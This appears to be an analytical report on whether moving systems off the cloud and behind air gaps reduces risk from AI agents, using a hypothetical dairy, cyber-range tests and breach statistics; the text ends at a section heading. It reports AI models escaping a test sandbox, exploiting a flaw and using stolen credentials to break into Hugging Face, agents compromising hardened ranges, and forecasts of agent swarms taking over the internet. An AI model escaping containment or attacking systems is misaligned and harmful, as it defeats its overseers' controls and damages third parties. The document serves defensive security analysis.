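# Would moving to air-gapped and on-premise computing reduce the risk from AI agents?

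## What the proposal is and the argument for it

Most organisations keep much of their software and data on computers that belong to other companies, and nearly all have some connection to the internet. In 2026 a number of executives and security specialists argued that organisations should bring systems back onto servers they own, cut them off from the internet, or do both. Their main reason was a run of attacks by AI agents, which are AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, found a previously unknown flaw that let them onto the internet, and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). In August more than 100 organisations backed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber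 defense*, which warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet in six to 12 months. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reported his forecast alongside other researchers' doubts. By October some owners were disconnecting their sites. *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) reported that sites around the world had gone offline after AI found vulnerabilities that could affect 70% of them.

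Eric Vaughan, who runs the software companies GFI Software, IgniteTech and Khoros, makes the case most directly in his essay "AI Can't Kill Us If It Can't Reach Us". According to Dolejš's *Firma řízená agenty*, a Czech account of a talk Vaughan gave in Prague, Vaughan starts by splitting AI safety into two problems. He considers making models trustworthy a research problem that could take an unknown amount of time to solve, whereas limiting what they can reach is an engineering problem that engineers already know how to solve. Vaughan also argues that firewalls and separate control networks always had holes, but worked because a skilled person needed weeks to find the one badly configured machine. He says these defences are no longer enough because agents have made that search much easier.

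He would take off the public internet only those systems whose capture could endanger many lives at once: control of the power grid, water and sewage works, settlement of national payments, air traffic control, emergency dispatch, and the command of weapons. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was similarly selective when it told small water systems to disconnect their controllers without asking them to give up email. He would also let nothing into the disconnected systems from outside and bar their operators from installing AI on them.

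Other people recommend a similar move for different reasons. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a February report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that predates the summer's attacks, argues for running AI on isolated networks in defence, research and critical infrastructure, chiefly because a cloud provider can see everything its clients ask. In TechRadar's *Why businesses are shifting from cloud to on-prem amid the agent boom*, a product director at Minisforum, which sells such hardware, recommends that firms buy their own hardware for AI, mostly to save money and keep control of data. Even if he is right about the costs, saving money does not make a firm harder to break into.

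### From cloud to air gap

These proposals sit at different points on one scale, which runs from renting everything over the internet to having no connection at all.

Cloud computing is computing that an organisation rents and uses over a network. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard US definition, lists five characteristics, two of which matter for security. Customers get access over a network from ordinary devices such as phones and laptops, and the provider serves many customers from one shared pool of machines. On-premise computing is computing the organisation owns and runs itself. Network separation means keeping internal systems on a different network from the one that connects to the internet, with separate cables and machines or with software rules.

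An air gap goes further. The Committee on National Security Systems, a US government body that sets security standards, defines it as a separation between two systems that have no physical connection and no automatic logical connection, so data crosses only by hand and under human control (CNSS, 2015).

For example, a dairy company with 200 employees might have email, an accounts system, a customer database, an online shop and the controllers that run its pasteurising line. Those controllers are operational technology (OT), meaning computers that run physical processes. The table shows this company at each step down the scale.

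| Step | What the dairy does | What still connects it to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud | Rents email, accounts and database; the pasteurising line sends readings to an online dashboard | Login pages that anyone can load; the provider's staff and systems; machines it shares with other customers; the dashboard link |
| On-premise | Runs the same software on servers in its own building | Incoming email, web browsing, remote login for staff, the online shop, software updates, the equipment maker's remote service link |
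| Network separation | Moves the database and the pasteurising line to an internal network; office computers stay on the internet | A gateway that lets orders in and production figures out; updates that pass through it; any forgotten device that sits on both networks |
| Air gap | Removes every cable and wireless link between the internal network and anything else | Employees with USB drives, the service technician's laptop, newly bought equipment |

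People most often confuse the top two rows. An on-premise system can still be connected to the internet. If the dairy moves its database from a provider's data centre to its own basement, the owner of the machine changes, but if staff can still log in from home, so can anyone who steals a password. Mell and Grance separate location from connection for the same reason, and say that a private cloud, which serves a single organisation, may be on that organisation's premises or elsewhere. The TechRadar piece likewise assumes that most firms will run AI agents on local machines and use the cloud for heavy jobs.

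A second common confusion is between separation by software and a physical gap. Vaughan stresses this distinction in his reading of the July incident. He points out that OpenAI's models ran on a shared cloud computer that was still physically connected, and that only a setting amounting to "internet off" kept them off the internet. The models got around it through one internal service that everybody had overlooked.

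Some arrangements fall between the rows. A data diode is hardware that physically allows data to flow in only one direction, so the dairy could send out production figures while nothing came back. Vaughan accepts diodes where data has to leave a critical system. A system connected this way is not air-gapped under the CNSS definition, because the diode is a physical link and works automatically. He also wants private lines between critical sites, like those that once joined banks, which would leave each site reachable from the others. His proposal is therefore somewhat less strict than the word "unplug" suggests.

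An organisation can also put different systems on different steps. The dairy might leave its email in the cloud and air-gap its pasteurising line. "Retreat" here means moving a system down the table, and its effect depends on which system moves and how far.

### Three risks under one name

"The risk from AI agents" may mean any of three events, and moving to air-gapped and on-premise computing would not affect them equally.

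An AI agent may attack from outside. An offensive agent is one that breaks into computer systems, either on its own or because someone directs it to. It might find a flaw in the dairy's online shop, work its way to the customer database and copy it. Vaughan has this kind of attack in mind, as do most people who discuss air gaps.

The organisation's own agents may also do the damage. Suppose the dairy lets an agent read supplier emails and pay invoices. The agent may misunderstand a task and delete records, or an outsider may hijack it by prompt injection, which means planting text for the agent to read and treat as an instruction. Nobody has to break in, because the agent already has the access it needs.

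The company that supplies the AI may also fail, or an attacker may get into it. If the dairy's agents run on a model that another firm hosts, an outage there stops work at the dairy, and a breach there may expose the dairy's data even if the attacker never enters the dairy's own systems. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, mention a breach at Fireworks, which hosts AI models for other businesses, that affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. This kind of dependence existed before AI agents. Ortutay recalls that a faulty update from a single cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024.

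One incident can belong under two of these headings. In July, OpenAI's own agents got loose and attacked Hugging Face, so the same event was a breakout for one company and a break-in for the other. Sourbut (2026) uses the terms "breaking out" and "breaking in" in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, and adds two types he considers hypothetical but perhaps near: full escape and insider infiltration. His list covers only what a rogue AI might do, so it doesn't include provider outages.

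Leaving the cloud mainly addresses risks from the provider, and cutting the network connection mainly addresses risks from outside attackers. Neither does much about an agent that the dairy itself installs next to the pasteurising line, which is why Vaughan has a rule against installing one there.

### Isolating the target and isolating the agent

The phrase "air gap" also comes up in a separate debate about how developers should test their models. For *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Alspach spoke to security specialists who wanted the most capable models tested on dedicated machines with no physical link to the internet or to other systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told him that a sandbox, a software enclosure meant to keep a program away from everything else, was no longer enough. In October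 more than 400 scientists signed an open letter calling for the same isolation for advanced models with hacking abilities, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026).

Those proposals isolate the agent, whereas Vaughan's isolates the target, which changes who has to act and who pays. A developer that air-gaps its tests protects everybody from the models under test. However, researchers in a French article, *Pourquoi ne peut-on pas simplement empêcher les IA malveillantes d'accéder à Internet ?* ("Why can't we simply stop malicious AIs from reaching the internet?"), said that a strict air gap makes the tests less realistic. Air-gapped testing also gives no protection from a model after its release. This is especially true of open-weight models, because anyone can download their files and run them on their own machines, and developers have very little control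 over how they are used, as the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains.

The dairy has no power over AI developers, but it can disconnect its own pasteurising line, and this is a large part of the appeal of isolating the target. If no path leads to the line's controllers, the dairy also doesn't need to settle the dispute over agents' motives. The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that OpenAI's agents had done exactly what their training had taught them to do, and he blamed lax sandboxes. Others think it increasingly plausible that an AI could pursue an agenda of its own.

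### The argument for retreat

Set out in full, the case for isolating the target needs five premises.

1. Capable AI agents do harm mainly by reaching systems over a network.
2. Retreat removes that reach.
3. The routes that remain are harder to use, or attackers use them more rarely.
4. Retreat does not weaken an organisation's defences by as much as it removes threat.
5. The risk that retreat removes does not pass to others.

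If all five hold, retreat meaningfully reduces the risk from AI agents.

The claim that agents do harm over networks fits attacks from outside much better than it fits an agent the organisation has let in. How much a move to on-premise or air-gapped computing reduces agents' reach over networks depends on how far the organisation goes. Moving a database on-premise but leaving remote login on reduces it very little.

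With the network closed, a breach can still come through a hand-carried drive, a contractor's laptop, or an insider, meaning a person with authorised access who causes harm on purpose or by mistake. Such breaches may be rare today only because the network is easier to attack, in which case closing it would give attackers a reason to try these other routes.

Disconnecting a system weakens its defence because much of that defence now depends on a connection. Software makers send out repairs over the internet, and a disconnected system gets them only when somebody carries them in. This lengthens the exposure window, the time between a flaw becoming exploitable and its repair on a given system. The signatories of OpenAI's letter expect AI to help defenders clear away weaknesses that have built up over years, and an organisation that has disconnected its systems may miss some of that help.

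The last premise concerns displacement, which is when an attack prevented in one place happens by another route or to another victim. Attackers who fail at the dairy may try a nearby cheese factory. The dairy's owners can ignore this and still have a good reason to move to air-gapped or on-premise computing. A government that requires separation across whole sectors, as South Korea has done, has to consider displacement because it is also concerned with attacks on the cheese factory.

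An invented example shows how the premises combine. Suppose 1,000 dairies together suffer ten equally costly serious break-ins a year, eight over the network and two through insiders or carried devices. If every dairy installs an air gap and nothing else changes, two break-ins remain, a fall of 80%. Now suppose one attacker who has lost network access bribes an employee to get in, which makes three break-ins. Suppose also that the isolated systems run older software, so each break-in spreads further and costs twice as much. The dairies' losses then equal those from six of the original break-ins, a fall of 40%. If three of the other thwarted attackers succeed against cheese factories instead, at the original cost per break-in, the combined losses equal those from nine of the original break-ins, a fall of only 10%.

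Moving to air-gapped and on-premise computing meaningfully reduces risk only if total expected harm falls, counting every route and every victim and allowing for weaker defence. A reduction in attacks over the network is therefore not enough. Harm should also fall by more than it would if the organisation spent the same money on staying connected and fixing its flaws faster, since that is usually the alternative.

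An average can mislead when one possible failure would be far worse than the rest. A waterworks operator might sensibly accept more frequent small faults and slower repairs in return for a lower chance of an attack that poisons a town. That trade would make much less sense for the dairy's customer database.

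## What attacking AI agents can do and why a connection matters to them

The argument for moving to air-gapped and on-premise computing assumes that capable AI agents do harm mainly by reaching systems over a network. Testing that assumption requires knowing how well agents can now break into systems and how much of that ability depends on a connection.

### Why a reachable target suits an agent

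An attacker who can reach a system over a network can try something, see how the system responds and try again. Human attackers have always worked this way, but their time is expensive, so they have skipped most possible victims or given up on them early. Each attempt costs far less when an AI agent makes it.

Suppose each attempt on a reachable system has a 1% chance of success. An attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 10% chance of getting in at least once, while an agent that makes 300 has about a 95% chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is wrong for 300 attempts on one well-kept server, because they will all fail if the server has no usable flaw. The assumption is closer to the truth for one attempt on each of 300 organisations, because some of them will have neglected part of their security.

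According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that in an October campaign, a group based in China targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. The group planted malicious software at nine, fewer than 5% of its targets.

Quick feedback helps an agent too. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared attackers who use agents with those who don't. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that it found the agents work faster, search more exhaustively, learn instantly from their failures and are cheap to run at scale. An agent can learn from a failure only if it finds out what happened, and over a network it usually finds out at once.

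An air gap removes most of these advantages. Once the dairy's pasteurising line has no connection, an attacker needs somebody to carry something into the building, knowingly or not. Each attempt then takes about as much effort as it did before AI agents existed, and nobody can repeat it 300 times or run it against a thousand dairies in one night. The agent also can't see what happens inside and adjust its plan, or easily get stolen data out.

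### What the newest tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how well agents can attack by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the computing power each model could use, so each tenfold increase brought about the same gain, with no levelling off observed. An attacker with time and money could therefore get further by using more computing power, at least on networks like these.

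Those ranges are now out of date as a measure of the best models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results for the hardest one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for the model to find. Its defences included a special workstation for administrators and automatic protection software on individual machines (Zorz 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Each model started on a computer attached to the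 network, without a login to the company's systems, and had to gain administrator control of the research section.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released all three models between July and November, so the change from no successes to a perfect record took a few months. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both successful models did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to remain unbeaten for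 much longer.

If $168 is a typical price, an attacker with $100,000 could pay for about 600 such runs. However, the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding, so the result doesn't show whether a defender would have caught the models in time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and one of Windows' protections, and the machines lacked the security updates issued since September. A misconfigured router also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

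The range was entirely on-premise, which AISI called unusual today, so the models beat a company that was already off the cloud. They also had a network connection from the start. Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence of what an agent can do with a connection, but it provides no evidence that an agent could cross an air gap.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC's view that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise a proportion of British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards. The NCSC added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks, and it did not conclude that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expects open-weight models, which developers can barely control after release, to reach comparable ability during 2027, because they trail the best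 models by four to six months.

### What attackers have done since July

The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest public case of agents attacking a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's models needed a connection to leave their test environment and to enter Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could have tested them on machines with no physical link to the internet, but Hugging Face couldn't have disconnected its platform without closing it, because its business is sharing models over the internet.

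Since then, the public evidence has mostly been about people using agents as tools. On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running such campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The warning used the term "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to use it for AI (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). According to The Hacker News, people have so far chosen the victims and supervised the agents in the publicly known campaigns.

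Much of the warning concerns ARTEX, an open-source program that security testers can use to check a client's defences. Attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the public internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but withdrawing the program evidently did not stop its spread, which is one reason to look for protection on the target's side.

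Microsoft reported on 21 October that a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state had compromised ConnectWise, whose software other firms use to manage their clients' computers. The group's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 cloud customer accounts, each belonging to an organisation, and used ConnectWise's own access rights to enter customers' systems. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

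European agencies have reported similar speed. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that Switzerland confirmed its first attacks in which an AI agent helped with the intrusion, affecting at least two sectors. In Italy, the national cybersecurity agency watched six agents, one of which assigned tasks to the other five, compromise large numbers of systems within hours.

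In the Italian case, the agents used one breached machine to reach others that were not directly connected to the internet. The dairy's customer database would also lack a direct connection if it sat on an internal network behind a gateway. An agent needs only one chain of links to reach such a system, even if the owner might think of it as offline, and agents are good at searching for these chains. Network separation makes the chain longer and gives defenders more places to notice an intruder, but only an air gap is meant to break it altogether.

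It is hard to tell how common these attacks are. The NCSC reported on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors, but Martin's account of its post gives no total. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), sent out on 1 December, mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but gives no number and doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches.

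Reports of these attacks may also give a distorted view of how common they are. The NCSC finds current tools noisy and easy to detect, so agencies probably notice a larger share of agent attacks than of careful human ones. If later tools are quieter, reports could fall while attacks increase.

### Which ways in need a connection

Intruders commonly get into an organisation by exploiting a flaw in its software, using stolen credentials, sending deceptive messages to its staff (phishing), or going through a supplier. Some of these routes depend on a connection more than others. The table uses the dairy's pasteurising line as the target and assumes it originally had a link to the outside.

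| Way in | Connection it needs | What remains after an air gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited flaw | A live path to the flawed system | The flaw, for anyone who brings something in by hand |
| Stolen credentials | A login page or remote access point the attacker can load | Use by someone physically at the line |
| Phishing | A path to an employee, and then a path from that employee's computer to the line | Employees who carry an infected file across |
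| Supplier | A standing remote link, or a delivery of software or equipment | Deliveries and visits |

The first two routes need a live connection to the target, and they gain most from agents' ability to make many attempts with little effort. Phishing needs a connection to a person instead. The dairy will still want email after it isolates the pasteurising line, so phishing messages will keep arriving, but an intruder on an office computer will have no path to the line.

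Suppliers are the least predictable route for an attack. The ConnectWise attackers used standing remote access, so they could not have reached a customer without such a link. But an air gap does not keep out a harmful software update from a supplier if an employee loads it by hand.

Neither CISA's alert nor the FBI's warning breaks down the recent incidents by how the attackers got in, so they don't show what share of agent attacks an air gap would have stopped. The campaigns that they and Microsoft describe in any detail used connections at every stage. This supports the premise that agents need a connection, but attackers use agents against connected systems partly because almost everything is connected. The record would look much the same whether agents couldn't attack isolated systems or nobody had yet had a reason to try.

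### Faster and cheaper, but mostly not new

The main argument against disconnecting is compatible with nearly all of this evidence. In CISA's view, the new tools add speed and scale but do not change attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. The NCSC likewise found that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that best practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. If so, an organisation that patches its software promptly, uses strong login methods and monitors its network already has most of the protection that disconnecting would bring, and can still use the internet.

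The timing of the British reports fits this reply. On 3 November, officials were pointing to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the NCSC announced the marked rise. Both statements can be true if agents have mostly been exploiting old weaknesses that owners had left open for years, though new reports may simply have come in during those three weeks.

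The 1,000 invented dairies suffered eight network break-ins a year. The NCSC gave no percentage for "nearly everything", so this example assumes that good practice prevents 90% of break-ins. If every dairy follows it, 0.8 break-ins a year remain for air gaps to prevent. If only half do, and the break-ins had been evenly spread across the dairies, 4.4 remain. If none do, all eight remain. How much disconnecting adds therefore depends mostly on how well an organisation would have looked after its connected systems, and this varies a great deal.

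Advocates of disconnection reasonably reply that organisations have known about good practice for decades and many still don't follow it. Agents make each lapse more dangerous. The NCSC warned that a forgotten access key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, can now be found in minutes. A defender has to keep every reachable system properly maintained, constantly, whereas removing a connection is a single decision that protects against flaws the owner doesn't know about. The disconnection still needs checking, because people add new links.

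The Zero Energy range is a more serious problem for the reply, because AISI followed many of the recommended practices when it built the range and two models still got through. The attacks seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, but the best models can also find paths that nobody planted. CISA's and the NCSC's reassurance applies to the tools criminals were using in autumn 2026, and it may not hold in 2027 if open-weight models catch up as the NCSC expects. Criminals' lack of skill may slow this down for a while. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums were still looking for tutors to show them how to run the free tools. He expects paid services could remove that obstacle.

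The two sides disagree less about policy than this dispute suggests, because the agencies that recommend ordinary practice include selective disconnection in it. CISA's list of actions starts with limiting internet-facing systems and also includes segmenting internal networks. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* calls minimising exposed systems one of the most effective ways to reduce the number of exploits, especially for administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology. Canada's government has said it may temporarily take some public web pages and services offline while it installs patches.

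Britain's NCSC gives the strictest advice on systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. It wants owners to replace them or take them off the internet, and until then to assume that an intruder may already be inside. For systems that stay connected, it asks for repairs within hours. A small organisation such as the dairy will struggle to do that for every machine, but it has a better chance if fewer of them are reachable. Its online shop has to stay connected, but the dairy would probably lose little by disconnecting an old controller on the pasteurising line that only sends readings to a dashboard.

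## Leaving the cloud while staying connected

The dairy's smallest step away from the cloud would be to move its email, accounts and customer database from a provider's data centre to a server in its own basement, while staff go on logging in from home. Because the login page would still be open to the internet, agents could reach the system over the network almost as easily as before. The move would also change who looks after the system, which can raise or lower the risk.

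### Who patches, who monitors and who holds the keys

| Job | In the cloud | On an owned server that stays online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching | The provider repairs its own system once, for all customers | The dairy installs each repair after the software maker releases it |
| Monitoring | The provider watches its systems; the dairy sees the logs the provider chooses to share | The dairy can see everything, if it has somebody to look |
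| Signing keys | The provider holds keys that vouch for the logins of many customers | The dairy holds its own |
| Passwords and permissions | The dairy | The dairy |

When an employee logs in, the system issues a token, a small piece of data that works like a day pass, and signs it with a secret signing key. The mail server admits anyone who presents a properly signed token, so a thief who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts without knowing their passwords.

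The bottom row is the same in both columns because cloud customers still choose their own passwords and decide who may see what. That is why the group that compromised ConnectWise could try to sign in to customers' cloud accounts.

Much of the work of running software on-premise is patching it. In *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange*, written for the cyber insurer Coalition, Andersen (2025) writes that small firms valued running their own email server for the control and reliability, but that it required dedicated hardware, constant patching and IT expertise. Microsoft ended normal support for the 2016 and 2019 versions of Exchange on 14 October 2025 and offered a six-month paid extension. Once that extension ends, firms still running these versions get no fixes for newly discovered flaws.

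### Two campaigns that spared the cloud versions

Microsoft sells email software that customers run themselves, Exchange Server, and a version that Microsoft runs for them, Exchange Online. SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents, also comes in both forms. Because one company makes both, attacks on these products give about the closest comparison available between self-run and cloud systems.

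In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers operating from China were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server. Criminal groups soon began exploiting them too. Microsoft said that the flaws did not affect Exchange Online. It counted nearly 400,000 Exchange servers worldwide on 1 March. A little over 100,000 were still unpatched on 9 March, and 82,000 a few days later. The clean-up was fast by industry standards, but about 30,000 servers were still vulnerable three weeks after the disclosure, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

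The FBI says more than 12,700 American organisations were victims, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. An earlier Justice Department announcement said the group had targeted over 60,000, so roughly one in five attempts succeeded. Patching a server did not remove an intruder who was already inside. At the end of March, hundreds of American servers still contained tools the attackers had left to regain access, and in April the department carried out a court-authorised operation to remove them.

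The SharePoint campaign of July 2025 was smaller, but it is harder to blame on careless owners. Microsoft's regular July update included fixes, but attackers were using a way round them by 18 July at the latest, as Computing's *Microsoft issues emergency patches for SharePoint zero-day vulnerabilities* reports. Even owners who had installed the update the day it came out were therefore exposed. Microsoft released emergency updates within days. Its *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) confirms that the July update only partially fixed the flaws and that SharePoint Online was not affected.

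Eye Security's *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) gives the best count of victims. The Dutch company scanned more than 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July and confirmed break-ins on 396 of them, at 145 organisations in 41 countries. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft also saw one group deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 10,700 SharePoint servers were still reachable from the internet during the campaign. Some of those would already have had the repair.

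Customers of the cloud versions were protected from both campaigns without having to do anything. Microsoft noted that mostly small and medium-sized businesses use Exchange Server, and such firms rarely have security specialists, so some of the 2021 damage was due to the owners' lack of expertise rather than to running the servers on-premise. Lack of expertise explains less of what happened in 2025, when government bodies accounted for 30% of the confirmed SharePoint infections.

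Flaws in self-run products are also more likely to become public. A software maker has to publish them because its customers must install the repair. Cloud providers can fix their own systems quietly, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that examined major incidents, found that providers do not always disclose flaws that need no action from customers. The cloud versions probably had flaws that were never made public.

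### When the provider fails

The best-documented failure on the cloud side occurred in May and June 2023, when a group that investigators link to the Chinese state read mail in Exchange Online accounts at 22 organisations and in the personal accounts of more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred".

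The attackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft was replacing such keys by hand at the time, but stopped altogether after the process caused a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still in use. A separate flaw let a consumer key open business and government accounts as well. Together, the key and the flaw gave the attackers a way into essentially any Exchange Online account. When the Board finished its review nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still did not know how the attackers had got the key.

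The State Department's security staff, not Microsoft, detected the theft. They spotted unusual access to the department's mail systems on 15 June, and the next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written themselves. The rule relied on a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. A customer on an ordinary plan, such as the dairy, would not have had that log, and no change to its own settings or passwords would have kept the attackers out. Most victims learned of the theft only because Microsoft identified them, and some mistook the warning emails for spam.

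After the State Department raised the alarm on 16 June, Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June and finished the remaining fixes by 3 July. The fixes covered every customer within 17 days, whereas in 2021 tens of thousands of Exchange servers were still vulnerable after three weeks.

The Board found that other cloud providers already had controls that Microsoft lacked, and it recommended that all providers adopt such controls and include basic logs at no extra charge. It did not conclude that the government should take its mail back from the cloud. Much of the 2023 failure was therefore due to Microsoft's security culture, which the Board called inadequate. But customers can't easily tell from outside which provider has a better security culture, and switching takes a long time.

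### One large failure or many small ones

The 2023 cloud attack hit 22 organisations, while the 2021 on-premise attack hit more than 12,700 in the United States alone. But the 2023 attackers could have opened almost any account. They chose a few hundred because they were spies who wanted particular people's mail. An attacker with AI agents to sort through whatever it stole would have less reason to be selective.

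For the invented dairies, the safer choice depends on how likely a cloud provider is to fail in a way that exposes all of them at once. Suppose all 1,000 run their own connected servers and together suffer eight network break-ins a year. Moving to a single cloud provider might cut that to two through better patching. If the chance of a failure that exposes every dairy is 1 in 500 in any year, it adds an average of two break-ins a year, for a total of four, and the cloud is safer. If the chance is 1 in 100, it adds ten, for a total of twelve, and keeping their own servers is safer. The break-even point is 6 in 1,000. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure, and these failures are so rare that claims records won't provide one soon.

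Separately owned servers can also share the same flaws. All of the nearly 400,000 Exchange servers ran one company's software and were open to the same attack. Some were protected because attackers had to go from server to server, which took time. AI agents can do this kind of work quickly, so being one target among many has been giving less protection. Agents may also get better at attacking providers, though a provider with thousands of security staff is probably using its own agents to look for flaws.

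### What insurers' claims add

Insurers have data on many more ordinary firms than government inquiries do. At-Bay, an American insurer that covers close to 40,000 businesses, can compare its claims with the technology each customer uses. At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025) reports that firms with a self-run VPN were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with a cloud-based VPN or none. A VPN (virtual private network) lets staff reach an internal network from outside. If the dairy moves its database to the basement and wants people to use it from home, it will probably buy a VPN.

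According to At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*, firms with Cisco or Citrix VPN devices were 6.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with no detectable VPN, and firms with other self-run VPN devices were 3.7 times as likely. At-Bay attributes some of the cloud services' advantage to central patching, which keeps customers from falling behind on updates.

Attackers have since relied on these devices even more. In At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), VPNs were the way in for 38% of ransomware claims in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, among claims where At-Bay could identify the entry point. One criminal group, Akira, was behind more than 40% of the 2025 ransomware claims. It targeted firms that owned SonicWall devices, whatever their size or business, and often encrypted their files within hours or even minutes of getting in. Two-thirds of its attacks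 came at night or on weekends. Every victim that escaped full encryption had professionals watching its systems around the clock. An owner can buy that service for an on-premise server, but has to remember to arrange and pay for it.

Firm size seriously confounds these ratios. In 2025 firms with revenue of $100 million to $500 million made ransomware claims about four and a half times as often as firms with less than $25 million, and larger firms are also more likely to have a VPN. If most firms with self-run devices are large, size alone could produce much of a fourfold gap. A firm without a VPN may also have no internal network worth breaking into. At-Bay sells round-the-clock monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that firms need it. Akira's campaign centred on one make of device, so part of the 2025 figure reflects problems specific to that manufacturer.

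Sophos (2026), a security company that surveys ransomware victims, found that malicious email and phishing accounted for half of all incidents and exploited flaws for only 18%. At-Bay, by contrast, had no ransomware claim in 2025 that began with email. The two may disagree partly because they count differently. If a criminal tricks an employee out of a password and uses it to log in through the VPN, the victim may well report phishing while the insurer records the VPN. Both could then be right, and the attacker would still have entered through a device the company owns.

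In 2023, claims by users of the email server Microsoft Exchange were 55% above At-Bay's average, and claims by users of Google Workspace, a cloud service, were 54% below it, according to *Email-driven cyber claims rose nearly 25% in 2023*. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of who runs the server from the effect of who wrote the software. Claims also differ between cloud services. Coalition found in 2023 that firms using Microsoft 365 were more than twice as likely to make a claim as firms using Google Workspace, as Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters* reports. In At-Bay's 2024 data the gap had narrowed, with Microsoft 365 at 13% above average and Google at 29% below. Many email claims involve fraud, in which a convincing message persuades somebody to pay a false invoice, and the location of the mail server makes little difference to that.

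### What breaches cost

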